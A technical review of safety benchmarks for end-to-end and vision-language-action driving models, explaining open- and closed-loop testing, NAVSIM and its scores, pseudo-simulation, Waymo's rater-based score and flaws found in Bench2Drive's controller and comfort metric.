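# Safety benchmarks for end-to-end and vision-language-action driving models: what exists and what is missing

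## What driving models do and what a safety benchmark is

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that takes in camera images, sometimes with other sensor data, and outputs a path for the car to follow or commands for its steering, throttle and brakes. Developers train the whole network to produce that output, mostly on recordings of human drivers. A vision-language-action model (VLA) does the same job but includes a language model, so it can also take written instructions and, in many cases, write out reasons for its driving. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are shared tests with fixed scoring rules. The benchmarks measure different things, and a high score on one is often weak evidence that a model will do well on the others.

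### One crossing, three kinds of driving system

In a modular driving system, separate programs run in sequence, each passing its results to the next. Suppose a car is approaching a crossing at 40 km/h and a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. A perception module turns the camera, radar and lidar (laser-ranging) data into a list of objects, including the pedestrian, with their positions and speeds. A prediction module estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. A planning module picks a path that stops short of the crossing, and a controller brakes the car to follow that path.

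*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues) traces this design to the robot cars of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency. Its known weakness is that errors pass from one module to the next uncorrected. If the perception module misses a pedestrian, the planner won't stop for them. But that failure is easy to find, because an engineer can see in the log that the pedestrian is missing from the object list and tell which module to fix.

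An end-to-end model replaces the sequence of programs with one trained network. It usually outputs a set of waypoints (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, each giving the position the car should reach at a future time step. The car brakes if the points bunch together before the crossing and keeps going if they run evenly across it. If it keeps going, the engineer can't tell from the waypoints why. The network may have missed the pedestrian, detected her but misjudged her speed, or used a shortcut, such as continuing at the car's current speed.

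Current end-to-end models are somewhat less opaque than the "black box" label suggests. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines "end-to-end" by the goal of training and allows plenty of internal structure. UniAD, an influential model from 2023, has recognisable parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all trained to serve the final plan. Engineers can therefore sometimes read an object list or an occupancy map out of the network, but developers use some of these outputs only during training and drop them from the deployed model. Even when an output remains and is correct, the model may still choose an unsafe action. Guan and colleagues think the serious version of the "black box" complaint is that failures are hard to localise when developers optimise the whole stack jointly, which seems right.

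VLAs grew out of vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. Given the crossing, a VLM might write that a pedestrian is about to cross and the car should yield, and its job would end there. A VLA adds a part that outputs the action. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write this as

a = H(F(x))

The inputs x are typically six to eight camera images, the car's own speed and steering angle, and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". F is the vision-language network that combines them, and H is the "action head" that turns F's internal state into waypoints or control commands. In some models, H is just the language output, with the coordinates written as text. In other designs, a slow VLM gives guidance and a faster planner drives.

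At the crossing, the VLA may then output a sentence as well as a path. Hu and colleagues warn that this explanation need not reflect what caused the action, because the model generates it, so it is not a reliable substitute for the missing perception log. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes a case very close to the pedestrian scene. In Alpamayo-1.5, a driving VLA, evidence of a hazard was present in both the internal visual representation and the written reasoning, yet it had little effect on braking. The researchers then fed the missing constraint into the path-generating step and left the network itself unchanged. Footprint intrusion, where the planned path enters space that an obstacle occupies, fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, so the model could already produce a safe plan. The full causal analysis covers only this model, though the paper also reports weak responses to hazards in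 others.

### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, the model receives images from a recorded drive and outputs a path, which a program scores. The next image comes from the recording, whatever path the model planned. If the model plans to roll through the crossing at 40 km/h but the human driver braked, the next frame still shows the car slowing down. Such tests require few resources and are easy to repeat. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists accumulating errors, interaction between road users, and recovery from mistakes as things they cannot measure.

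In a closed-loop test, each action moves the vehicle, and the new position determines the next image. A model that keeps moving gets closer to the pedestrian and may hit her. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls closed-loop testing the more faithful measure of driving quality but says that safety concerns restrict it to simulation. Companies do run closed-loop tests on real roads, but Guan and colleagues note that outsiders cannot reproduce them or compare them fairly.

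Many tests fall between the two. *DriveE2E* (2025) sorts them by where the camera images come from and by what controls the other road users. Its own benchmark renders new images as the car moves but replays everyone else's movements from recordings. A pedestrian in such a test keeps walking as recorded, even if the car fails to stop and a real person would have jumped back.

The labels "open-loop" and "closed-loop" are also imprecise. Hu and colleagues list NAVSIM among closed-loop evaluations but head its results table "Open-Loop Planning". NAVSIM simulates one plan for a few seconds from a recorded scene, without replanning. Anyone comparing two "closed-loop" scores should check what feeds back into the model in each evaluation.

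### Out of distribution, and outside the design domain

A situation is out of distribution when it is unlike the model's training data. The crossing might have unfamiliar road markings, or the pedestrian might be pushing a wardrobe on a trolley. The model's own mistakes can also lead it into such situations. Guan and colleagues describe how a model trained to imitate human drivers drifts slightly off the human path, reaches positions that are rare in its training data, and makes larger errors there. Open-loop tests mostly miss this problem because the recording always puts the car back where the human driver was.

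The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, places, speeds, weather and traffic in which a driving system's maker intends it to work. A maker might specify dry motorways in one country, below a certain speed. Despite the similar abbreviation, ODD is different from "out of distribution" (OOD). The maker chooses the ODD, whereas a situation is OOD if it differs from the data the model was trained on.

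A wet night at an urban crossing may fall inside a system's operational design domain (ODD) and still be rare in its training data. This is worrying because a system that only checks its ODD has nothing to trigger a handover of control. If a benchmark does not state the weather, roads and speeds in its test cases, the maker cannot match its score to an ODD.

### What turns a dataset into a benchmark

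A benchmark needs more than a collection of recorded drives. Guan and colleagues say a planning benchmark must define the model's inputs and outputs, the mix of scenarios, the metrics and the rules for comparison. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), by the driving-research group KE:SAI, describes a similar approach called the "common task framework", in which every team develops on the same data and follows one fixed protocol, the organisers withhold the test cases, and the results go on a public leaderboard. Researchers in speech, language and vision have worked this way since the 1980s. KE:SAI is promoting its own competition here, the AlpaSim challenge, which it runs with NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab, but the challenge is still a useful example of how the parts work.

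Shared development data makes it less likely that a team wins because it has a larger private collection of drives. The AlpaSim developer kit lets teams train on two datasets together, one with 1,700 hours of driving and the other with 120 hours of public sensor data.

The protocol sets the test conditions. AlpaSim requires a model to fit in 16 GiB of graphics memory and sets a target of ten plans per second. Without such limits, a model can score well while taking too long to produce a plan, as KE:SAI concedes about its earlier benchmark NAVSIM. At 40 km/h, the car in the crossing scene travels about 11 metres during each second of delay. Guan and colleagues warn that differences in image preprocessing or controller settings can also shift a driving score substantially.

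The metric is the part of the protocol that scores a drive, and it reflects a judgement about what good driving is. If the human driver in the recording stopped two metres before the crossing and the model plans to stop seven metres before it, a metric based on distance from the human path gives a five-metre error at the end, while one based on collisions gives no error.

A held-out test set consists of cases that developers never see during training and tuning. AlpaSim teams submit a packaged program, and the organisers run it on thousands of private scenes from ten countries. Every team gets the same fixed number of official attempts, which limits how far anyone can tune a model to the test by trial and error. The results appear on a public leaderboard. NAVSIM's first challenge, in 2024, drew 463 submissions from 143 teams, so the format gets people to take the same test.

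A benchmark ranks models, whereas a technical standard or regulation sets requirements that a product can fail even if every rival is worse. In the scores that Hu and colleagues collected at the end of 2025, the highest success rate on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated routes built around difficult situations, was about 67%. That score ranked first, but Bench2Drive has no pass mark for judging whether it is good enough for driving on real roads.

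The system under test also differs. Research benchmarks often score a learned planner, while a product may add monitors, emergency braking and a fallback system. A manufacturer has to show that the complete vehicle is acceptable in its ODD, sometimes through a safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence. Guan and colleagues write that benchmark safety "is not the same as operational safety assurance", and that public evidence on end-to-end models is still mostly benchmark performance.

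### Three properties worth testing

**Perception robustness** is how well a model performs when its camera images get worse. The crossing and the pedestrian stay the same, but there is rain on the lens, it is dark, or one camera has failed. A controlled test compares the model's driving on good images with its driving on degraded ones.

**Generalisation** is how well a model's performance holds up in new kinds of scene, such as a city, country or type of obstacle absent from its training data. The images can still be clear. The generalisation gap is the drop in score between familiar cases and matched unfamiliar ones. Fog can test both generalisation and tolerance of degraded images, because it degrades the image and may also be missing from the training data. To interpret a result, readers need to know whether the testers altered the images or changed the scene.

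**Logical consistency** means that a model's stated reasoning doesn't contradict itself, its answers to equivalent inputs agree, and its planned path matches its reasoning. A model that writes "yield to the pedestrian" and plans to accelerate is inconsistent. Consistency is weaker than faithfulness, which requires the stated reasoning to influence the action. For example, a model could write "yield" but brake only because the car ahead braked.

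*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, proposes testing directly whether a model's reasoning influences its actions. Researchers change the reasoning and check that the action changes in a predictable way, then change irrelevant text and check that the action stays the same. The survey treats whether the reasoning is true as a separate question. If a model's reasoning wrongly describes a crossing as empty and the model drives accordingly, the reasoning is consistent with the action and faithful, but the car could hit someone. A consistency score therefore cannot replace a driving score.

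### What the surveys say is missing

Hu and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that benchmarks such as NAVSIM and Bench2Drive assess safety and comfort but do not capture "reasoning failures, instruction-following errors, or cross-modal inconsistencies", a claim that prompted much of this discussion. Cross-modal inconsistencies are disagreements between a model's visual input, text output and driving actions. Jiang and colleagues had already found that driving tests and reasoning tests "remain disjoint", and they called for a unified "AI driver's licence".

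The 2026 surveys broadly agree. Tang and colleagues describe evaluation as fragmented: question-answering tests rarely check how an answer would affect the driving, and closed-loop tests rarely check whether the reasoning is faithful. Guan and colleagues raise a partly different problem. They say the field has no single protocol, and that one should combine elements such as realistic sensor data, reactive traffic, rare events and human preferences. They treat the link between language and action as a separate open problem. Because the four surveys draw on much the same literature, their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be.

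NAVSIM and Bench2Drive score models on measures such as collisions, progress and comfort, but not on the text the models write. Two models that drive identical paths get identical scores, even if one explains its driving sensibly and the other writes nonsense.

The claim was already slightly too broad for the whole field, since Hu and colleagues' own survey describes a test from the SimLingo project that scores whether a model's planned actions follow an instruction. Work in 2026 has narrowed the claim further. *VLADriveBench* (2026) evaluates the relationship between written reasoning and action, and *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests whether driving models react to imminent hazards in their path. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) addresses instructions that are dangerous in the current scene. An earlier system, LMDrive, had spread misleading instructions evenly along a route, while the new benchmarks place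 them at moments when obeying would be unsafe.

The evidence as of late 2026 suggests that tests for many of these risks exist, but they are separate, each with its own scenes and scoring rules. *SafeDriveVLA* describes the existing benchmarks as covering different links in the chain. For example, LingoQA measures whether answers about driving videos are true, and DriveBench measures how reliable models remain when the images or text are disturbed. *SafeDriveVLA* argues that a correct explanation, or a correct choice from a list of actions, does not establish that the car would then drive safely.

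There is also some doubt about whether the benchmarks do the half of the job that Hu and colleagues credited them with. *Comfortably Stuck* examines Bench2Drive's scoring and notes that several kinds of test use a similar comfort check. According to the paper, earlier researchers had not asked whether such a check still measures what it was calibrated to measure after it is moved into a closed-loop simulator.

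## Scores from recorded drives

The cheapest way to test a driving model is to score the paths it plans from recorded drives. Scoring methods have changed a lot since 2023, mostly because researchers kept finding bad plans that scored well.

### Distance from the human path

The older scores measure displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. If d₁, d₂, … dₙ are those distances in metres at n future moments, then the average and final displacement errors are

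ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

FDE = dₙ

Many papers call the same distance "L2 error". Both formulas treat the human's path as the only right answer, so they penalize other paths that would also have been fine.

KE:SAI gives an example in which the human driver was travelling at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane and safely slows to 70 km/h has an ADE of 18.75 m. A plan that keeps the speed but swerves 1.8 m to the right, off the road, scores about twenty times better, with an ADE of 0.90 m.

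The first figure is easy to reproduce. A car going 30 km/h slower falls 8.33 m further behind every second, and averaging that gap over eight points half a second apart gives 18.75 m. At high speed, a harmless change of pace quickly adds up to many metres of error, more than the metre or two of sideways error that is enough to take a car off the road.

### The planner with no camera

In 2023 most researchers measured planning on nuScenes, a dataset built for perception tasks such as object detection. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that planned from the car's own past path and speed, without camera or lidar data. It performed about as well as planners that used sensor data, and its average L2 error was about 20% lower.

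One objection was that a human had driven the past path, so it might reveal what the human would do next. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) left out the past path in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* Their network, Ego-MLP, received only the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, plus a driving command. Its average error was 0.35 m, compared with 0.46 m for UniAD and 0.37 m for VAD, two leading models that used cameras as well as the same information about the car's motion. Without the motion information, UniAD's error rose to 1.03 m. A rule that kept the car going straight at its current speed had an error of 0.83 m.

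This is largely because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where continuing as before is usually right. But the models had also learned to rely on this shortcut. When Li and colleagues replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, its perception failed completely, but its planned path hardly changed. When they gave it a false speed of 100 metres per second, the path became absurd.

These results show that a good nuScenes score was no evidence that a model was using its cameras, not that a car can drive without them. The rankings looked different when Li and colleagues counted how often planned paths crossed the road boundary. Ego-MLP's paths did so 2.93% of the time, against 1.59% for UniAD's. Li and colleagues also found that research groups had computed the standard metrics inconsistently, and that one popular baseline had used partly wrong reference paths.

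Some researchers thought the criticism of open-loop testing went too far. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that these tests are still useful because they are fast, and that the real problem is the choice of test scenes and metrics. I think later work mostly supports this view, since the benchmarks that replaced nuScenes kept using recorded images but changed the scenes and the scoring.

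Displacement error is still in use. *AutoE2E* (November 2026) ranks eight entries by ADE and FDE on 202 recorded moments. Its own model has the lowest average error up to three seconds ahead, and the much larger Qwen-Drive-1.0 has the lowest at five seconds. *AutoE2E* cautions that UniAD was not retrained on this dataset. It has not yet computed the error of a baseline that repeats the car's last action, the comparison most needed after the 2023 results.

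### NAVSIM and the PDM Score

NAVSIM replaced distance from the human path with checks on what would happen if the car followed the plan. The paper that introduced it, *NAVSIM* (2024), describes the procedure. The model sees a real scene once and plans the next four seconds. A simulated controller then drives a simple model of the car along that path on a bird's-eye map, in steps of a tenth of a second, while everyone else moves exactly as in the recording. The resulting score is

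PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12

- **NC (no at-fault collision)** is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits a road user.
- **DAC (drivable-area compliance)** is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and 0 if it leaves it.
- **TTC (time to collision)** drops from 1 to 0 if, at any step, the car would soon hit something by holding its speed and heading.
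- **C (comfort)** is 1 if acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within set limits.
- **EP (ego progress)** is the distance covered along the route, divided by an estimate of how far a safe planner could have got, with a maximum of 1.

A plan that passes every check and has progress of 0.6 scores (5 + 2 + 3) / 12, or 0.83. If the same plan leaves the road, DAC and the score are both 0. A plan with full progress that fails only the time-to-collision check scores 7/12, or 0.58. In the motorway example, KE:SAI's simplified version of the score gives 0.70 to slowing down and 0 to the swerve.

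Papers report the average scene score out of 100. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against calculating it by putting a model's average NC, DAC and so on into the formula, because the multiplication has to be done separately for each scene.

The weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from an earlier competition. They seem to have a limited effect on rankings, since the top three entries in the 2024 NAVSIM challenge kept their places when the organisers weighted the terms equally.

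The organisers also removed easy scenes, defined as those in which holding a constant speed and heading scored above 0.8, and that baseline's average fell from 79 to 22. They removed scenes where the human driver scored below 0.8 as well, to exclude labelling errors and ensure that an acceptable plan existed. This left about 103,000 scenes for training and 12,000 for the test set, known as navtest. On navtest, a network given only the car's motion and the navigation goal scored 65.6, while every model with sensors scored above 83.

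### Scoring above the human driver

The table compares some of those early results from *NAVSIM* with newer ones from *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The newer paper's planner, DriveSTA, generates 64 paths and picks the one with the highest predicted score. DriveSTA-Scale is the version trained with extra synthetic scenes.

| Planner on navtest | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
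|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and heading | 68.0 | 57.8 | 50.0 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Car's own motion and goal only | 93.0 | 77.3 | 83.6 | 62.8 | 65.6 |
| TransFuser | 97.7 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| ChainFlow-VLA | 99.2 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 91.9 | 94.8 |
| DriveSTA-Scale | 99.3 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 93.4 | 95.6 |
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

DriveSTA-Scale has the highest score in the comparison, 95.6, against 94.8 for the human. It scores higher because it makes more progress, which is where the human loses nearly all of their points. This does not make it safer than the human, since it fails some safety checks that the human always passes. The human's perfect safety marks result from how the organisers chose the scenes. A human who failed any of the three safety checks would have scored at most 0.58, so the organisers would have removed the scene.

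Navtest has 12,146 four-second scenes, or about 13.5 hours of driving. A model with an NC of 99.3 has at-fault collisions in roughly 85 or more of these scenes. That is a lot for a nearly perfect score, but it isn't a crash rate for real roads, because the scenes are unusually hard and the replayed traffic can't get out of the way.

The benchmark shows several signs of saturation. The three best models in the comparison score 95.6, 95.5 and 95.3. When the NAVSIM organisers trained TransFuser three times with different random seeds, its score varied with a standard deviation of 0.56. Rao and colleagues trained each configuration once and reported its best evaluation on the benchmark itself. NAVSIM has no standard validation set, as *S2Planner* notes, so developers have to build their own to avoid choosing models on the test set. Under these conditions, a lead of 0.1 points is very weak evidence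 that one model is better than another.

Many distinct paths also get exactly the same PDMS score because most of the checks are pass or fail, as *Adaptive-WAM* (2026) points out. Rao and colleagues generated variations of real human paths and found that 49% of them scored a full 100. PDMS may not distinguish a path that gives a cyclist plenty of room from one that only just passes every check.

Developers now also train on the score. Rao and colleagues ran their path variations through the evaluator and trained the model to produce the high-scoring ones. In 55% of the scenes where they kept such variations, at least one scored higher than the human's path. Almost all human paths scoring below 95 lost points only on progress, so in these scenes the score mainly rewards getting further than the human did. That may be good driving, but the score can't show whether it is once models are trained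 to raise it. KE:SAI, whose researchers helped create NAVSIM, says that teams now add a lot of complexity for marginal gains.

### The extended score

NAVSIM's second version uses the Extended PDM Score, or EPDMS. *Efficient World-Model Planning via Physics-Guided Search Distillation* (2026) gives its weights, which make the formula

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

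DDC covers driving direction. According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), it is 1 if the car travels less than 2 m the wrong way, 0.5 between 2 m and 6 m, and 0 beyond that. TLC covers traffic lights, and LK covers lane keeping. HC, "history comfort", refines the old comfort check, and EC, "extended comfort", measures whether successive plans agree. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) mistakenly expands HC and EC as "heading consistency" and "ego-centering".

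The earlier plan, with progress of 0.6 and every check passed, would have an EPDMS of 14/16, or 0.88, compared with a PDMS of 0.83. PDMS and EPDMS scores are therefore not comparable, even for the same plan.

EPDMS also includes a filter based on the human driver. If the human scored zero on a check in the recorded scene, the model automatically gets 1 on it. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) added this filter in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* because people sometimes have good reasons to break traffic rules, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, and because map labels are sometimes wrong. But the filter also means that a model isn't penalized for copying bad human driving, such as running a red light. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it could hide important failures.

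### Pseudo-simulation

Both formulas score a single plan that starts from where the human driver was. To test whether a model can recover from being somewhere else, Cao and colleagues added a second stage:

1. Before testing any model, the organisers reconstruct each scene from its recording with 3D Gaussian splatting. This technique represents a scene as a large collection of soft, coloured blobs, from which a computer can render new viewpoints.
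2. They choose start points around the place the human driver reached after four seconds. These lie every 0.5 m to either side, up to 2 m, and every 5 m along the road, within the range the car could have reached by braking or accelerating. The organisers give each point a plausible heading and recent motion, discard points where the car would already be breaking a rule, and render the camera images.
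3. The model plans from the original, real images. The simulator runs that plan for four seconds, which gives a score s₁ and a position where the car ends up. Other vehicles react to the car through a simple rule-based driver model, while pedestrians still follow the recording.
4. The model plans again from each rendered view, about twelve per scene on average, and each plan gets its own EPDMS.
5. A weighted average of these gives s₂. The weight of each view is proportional to exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance between its start point and the place where the model's first plan ended. The final score is s₁ × s₂.

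With the default σ² of 0.1, and assuming distances in metres, a view half a metre from the model's end position gets a raw weight of 0.29 and one a metre away gets 0.007. The nearest views therefore carry almost all the weight, so failures in places the model would not have reached have little effect on its score. Final scores look low because the scores from the two stages are multiplied. For example, 0.8 in the first stage and 0.7 in the second give 0.56.

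The method needs about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop run. Cao and colleagues report that its scores correlate better with closed-loop results than scores from one stage alone.

Cao and colleagues tested whether models fail in the second stage because the rendered images look odd. A planner trained only on real images scored 62.3 on the real views, 61.0 on rendered copies of the same views and 44.2 on rendered views from the shifted positions. The shift in position seems to account for most of the drop in score, at least for this planner.

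The official test set, navhard, has 450 real views and 5,462 rendered ones. The best entry on the March 2026 leaderboard, at 56.6, was PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that receives the true positions of everything around it. By November, Rao and colleagues listed a camera-based model, DriveZero-Scale, at 57.1. Navhard is further from saturation than navtest, but the total score can hide problems. Extra training data raised DriveSTA's total from 50.8 to 56.1, while its extended comfort on the rendered views, which measures how well successive plans agree, fell from 70.6 to 32.3.

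Even on navhard, the same model can have different scores in different sources. GuideFlow, for example, has 51.5 on the March leaderboard and 43.0 in the table by Rao and colleagues, perhaps because the versions of the model or the scorer differ. Cao and colleagues warn that switching the human filter on or off, or using a newer version of a standard numerical library, can affect the results. They discourage reporting EPDMS on navtest without the second stage, but researchers still do it. The best such score in the November comparison is 91.7, for WA-JEPA, and *SimWAM* (2026) lists the human driver at 90.3. A reader could therefore find both 91.7 and 57.1 given as the best EPDMS, although they come from different tests.

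### Waymo's rated paths

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes two problems with PDMS as reasons to ask people what good driving would look like. PDMS requires the position and motion of every object, which are hard to label for a flock of birds. It also gives zero to a car that leaves the road to avoid an accident.

Waymo's dataset has 4,021 segments with images from eight cameras: 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. The paper gives the total length as about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments at the stated 20 seconds each would total about 22. Waymo looked for rare events such as debris on the road, cyclists losing control and emergency vehicles. In a case study of 6.4 million miles of driving, an automatic search picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept around 30% of that. The claim that these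 events make up less than 0.03% of driving comes from this case study.

For each segment, labellers find the moment when the car has to make a decision. A separate model generates up to 64 possible paths, software reduces these to about a dozen, and raters choose three, including at least one good path. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters take off 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency.

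The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) then compares the model's plan with the three rated paths, at three and five seconds ahead. For each rated path,

score = rating × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

To get r, the program divides the model's distance from the rated path by the allowed distance, both sideways and lengthwise, and takes the larger result. At speeds above about 40 km/h, the allowed distances are 1 m sideways and 4 m lengthwise at three seconds, and 1.8 m and 7.2 m at five seconds. At walking pace, they are half as large. The program keeps the highest of the three scores at each time, averages the two scores it kept, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

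Suppose that at three seconds a plan is within the limits of a path rated 10, but at five seconds it is 2.7 m to one side of that path. If no other rated path is closer, the plan scores 10 at three seconds and 3.2 at five, for an average of 6.6.

RFS avoids the worst fault of displacement error because a model can match any of several good paths. Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between the two measures among 19 submissions. But RFS has no collision check, and a plan can get full marks while being almost a metre to the side of a good path, which matters near a cyclist. Because the minimum score is 4, RFS also doesn't show how bad a failure is. In one of the paper's examples, a model that turns right when every rated path turns left gets 4, the same as a plan that falls in an unrated gap between two acceptable manoeuvres.

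Results are now close together. In the 2025 challenge, the vision-language model Poutine scored 7.99. *DriveMA* (2026) reported 8.08 on the test set in May 2026, just ahead of RAP at 8.04. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) lists the human driver at 8.13, but that score is from the validation set, so it is only a rough guide to how much models can still improve.

Developers train models on this score, as they do with NAVSIM's. Poutine was trained on it, while AutoVLA was trained on ADE and scored 7.56, though the two models also differed in other ways. *DriveMA* used the 479 rated validation segments for reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* therefore treats the test set as the better guide to how well models generalise.

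### What the scores leave out

None of these tests simulates a continuous drive in which each of the model's decisions affects what it faces next. NAVSIM's first version replays the other traffic as recorded, and the reactive vehicles in the second keep strictly to the centre of their lanes. Pseudo-simulation tests recovery from a single displacement, not from errors that build up over many decisions. Waymo's test is also open-loop, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the resources needed to simulate realistic sensor data.

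NAVSIM does not limit memory or planning time, which also affects which models rank highest. Rao and colleagues timed ChainFlow-VLA at 1.3 seconds per plan on an NVIDIA H20 processor. DriveSTA-Scale takes 0.35 seconds, and a simpler version takes 0.15 seconds and scores about half a point less. The simpler version might well be the better choice on a vehicle, but it ranks lower.

Waymo's score ignores a model's written reasons, just as NAVSIM's scores do.

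Average scores also don't show where a model fails. The result tables in *NAVSIM* and in the papers by Cao and colleagues and Rao and colleagues split scores by component, and sometimes by stage, but not by weather or country. Navhard also lacks some difficult images, because the organisers removed scenes with water droplets or lens flare before reconstruction. Waymo's test set includes cities absent from its training data, which could allow a useful comparison between familiar and unfamiliar places. But Waymo has anonymised the city names, and the leaderboard results that *DriveMA* compares give only an overall score and one for a subset of especially hard scenes.

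## Scores from simulated driving

Closed-loop simulators let researchers test whether a model recovers from its own mistakes over a whole route.

### One step of the loop

The simulator repeats four operations many times a second:

1. It renders the images that the car's cameras would record from their current position.
2. The model plans a path from these images.
3. A controller converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the simulator works out where they take the car.
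4. The simulator moves the other road users and renders new images from the car's new position.

A car travelling at 40 km/h and pointing 2° too far to the right drifts sideways by about 0.4 m every second. The next image shows the road from a slightly wrong position and angle. A good model steers back, but one that has rarely seen the road from there may plan a worse path and end up further off course.

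Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, measured this effect at junctions for garage, a planner that KE:SAI supplies to researchers. When they placed the car where the human driver had been, its planned position two seconds ahead fell outside a 1 m corridor around the human's path in 2–3% of frames. When garage drove through the junction by itself, this happened in 12%.

### Bench2Drive and the Driving Score

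Most closed-loop research uses CARLA, an open-source simulator that renders its images with a game engine. Bench2Drive is a set of 220 CARLA routes, each about 150 m long and built around one difficult situation. The routes cover 44 kinds of situation, with five routes for each, across 12 simulated towns and 23 weather conditions. *BLUE* (2026) lists the five skills the routes test: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and responding to traffic signs. The other traffic reacts to the car being tested. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the official training set as 2 million labelled frames from 10,000 short clips.

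The main result is the Driving Score. For one route, the formula is

route score = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

RC is the percentage of the route the car completes, and each p is a penalty factor for one infraction. The Driving Score is the average over all routes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light.

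A car that completes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70, or 42. A car that gets stuck halfway without an infraction scores 50, and so does a car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route. The Success Rate is usually easier to interpret than this score. It is the share of routes finished without any infraction, so all three drives count as failures.

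### How the protocol changes the score

Researchers calculate the Driving Score in two ways. Under the CARLA v2 protocol, driving too slowly is an infraction that multiplies the score by 0.70 each time it occurs on a route. Three of these infractions reduce an otherwise perfect score of 100 to about 34. The Bench2Drive protocol moves speed into a separate Efficiency measure and allows more time for each route.

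Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the CARLA v2 protocol and 73.86 under the Bench2Drive protocol, although its driving is no better under the second. Scores that Wang and colleagues collected from several papers show similar gaps for other models.

| Model | CARLA v2 protocol | Bench2Drive protocol |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 |
| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 |
| Hydra-MDP | 52.80 | 59.95 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 |

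VAD is ahead of UniAD in the first column and behind it in the second. Variation between runs may explain some of this reversal, but a table that mixes the two protocols could easily show the models in the wrong order.

Bench2Drive's default controller causes a larger problem. It is supposed to steer towards a point on the model's planned path, but *Comfortably Stuck* found that it often steers towards a point on the official route instead, in more than half of all frames in some scenarios. It does so whenever the route point needs a smaller steering angle, or when the car has strayed far from where it should be. So the controller can bring a drifting car back to the route, or cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

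The researchers turned this behaviour off and reran two models on ten development routes. UniAD's Driving Score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and it no longer completed any route without an infraction. VAD's score barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. The researchers also tested a rule that ignores the cameras and drives towards the route at a constant 5 metres per second. It scored 48.57 under the default settings, almost as much as the two trained models.

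UniAD was also at a disadvantage because the route point it received was usually about 5 m ahead during training, but a median of 65 m ahead in the test. Correcting this as well raised UniAD to 26.06 and VAD to 59.32. The gap between them, which had been one point, was now 33. Ten routes are a small sample, but the corrected scores on the full 220 routes also put VAD ahead, by 46.18 to 37.58. Only these two of the study's eight models use the default controller, so the steering problem does not affect the newer models' scores.

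The comfort score is even less trustworthy. The scoring program divides a drive into one-second pieces and checks each for smoothness, so every second a car is stuck counts as perfectly smooth. The program also compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which inflates the rates relative to the limits by a factor of about 57 and makes ordinary driving look rough. Across the eight models, comfort had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent standing still. UniAD and VAD, which stood still for nearly half the time, had the two highest comfort scores. *Comfortably Stuck* proposes scoring comfort per metre driven, which reduces the correlation to 0.06.

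### The best scores of 2026

The same researchers ran all eight models on the full benchmark, so the results are easier to compare than scores from separate papers. Seven of the eight are below. PDM-Lite is a rule-based planner that receives the true state of the simulated world instead of camera images.

| Model | Driving Score | Success Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 96.59 | 91.19 |
| TFv6 | 94.47 | 85.91 |
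| SimLingo | 87.68 | 71.23 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 87.17 | 70.00 |
| ORION | 75.33 | 51.14 |
| VAD (corrected test) | 46.18 | 17.89 |
| UniAD (corrected test) | 37.58 | 10.96 |

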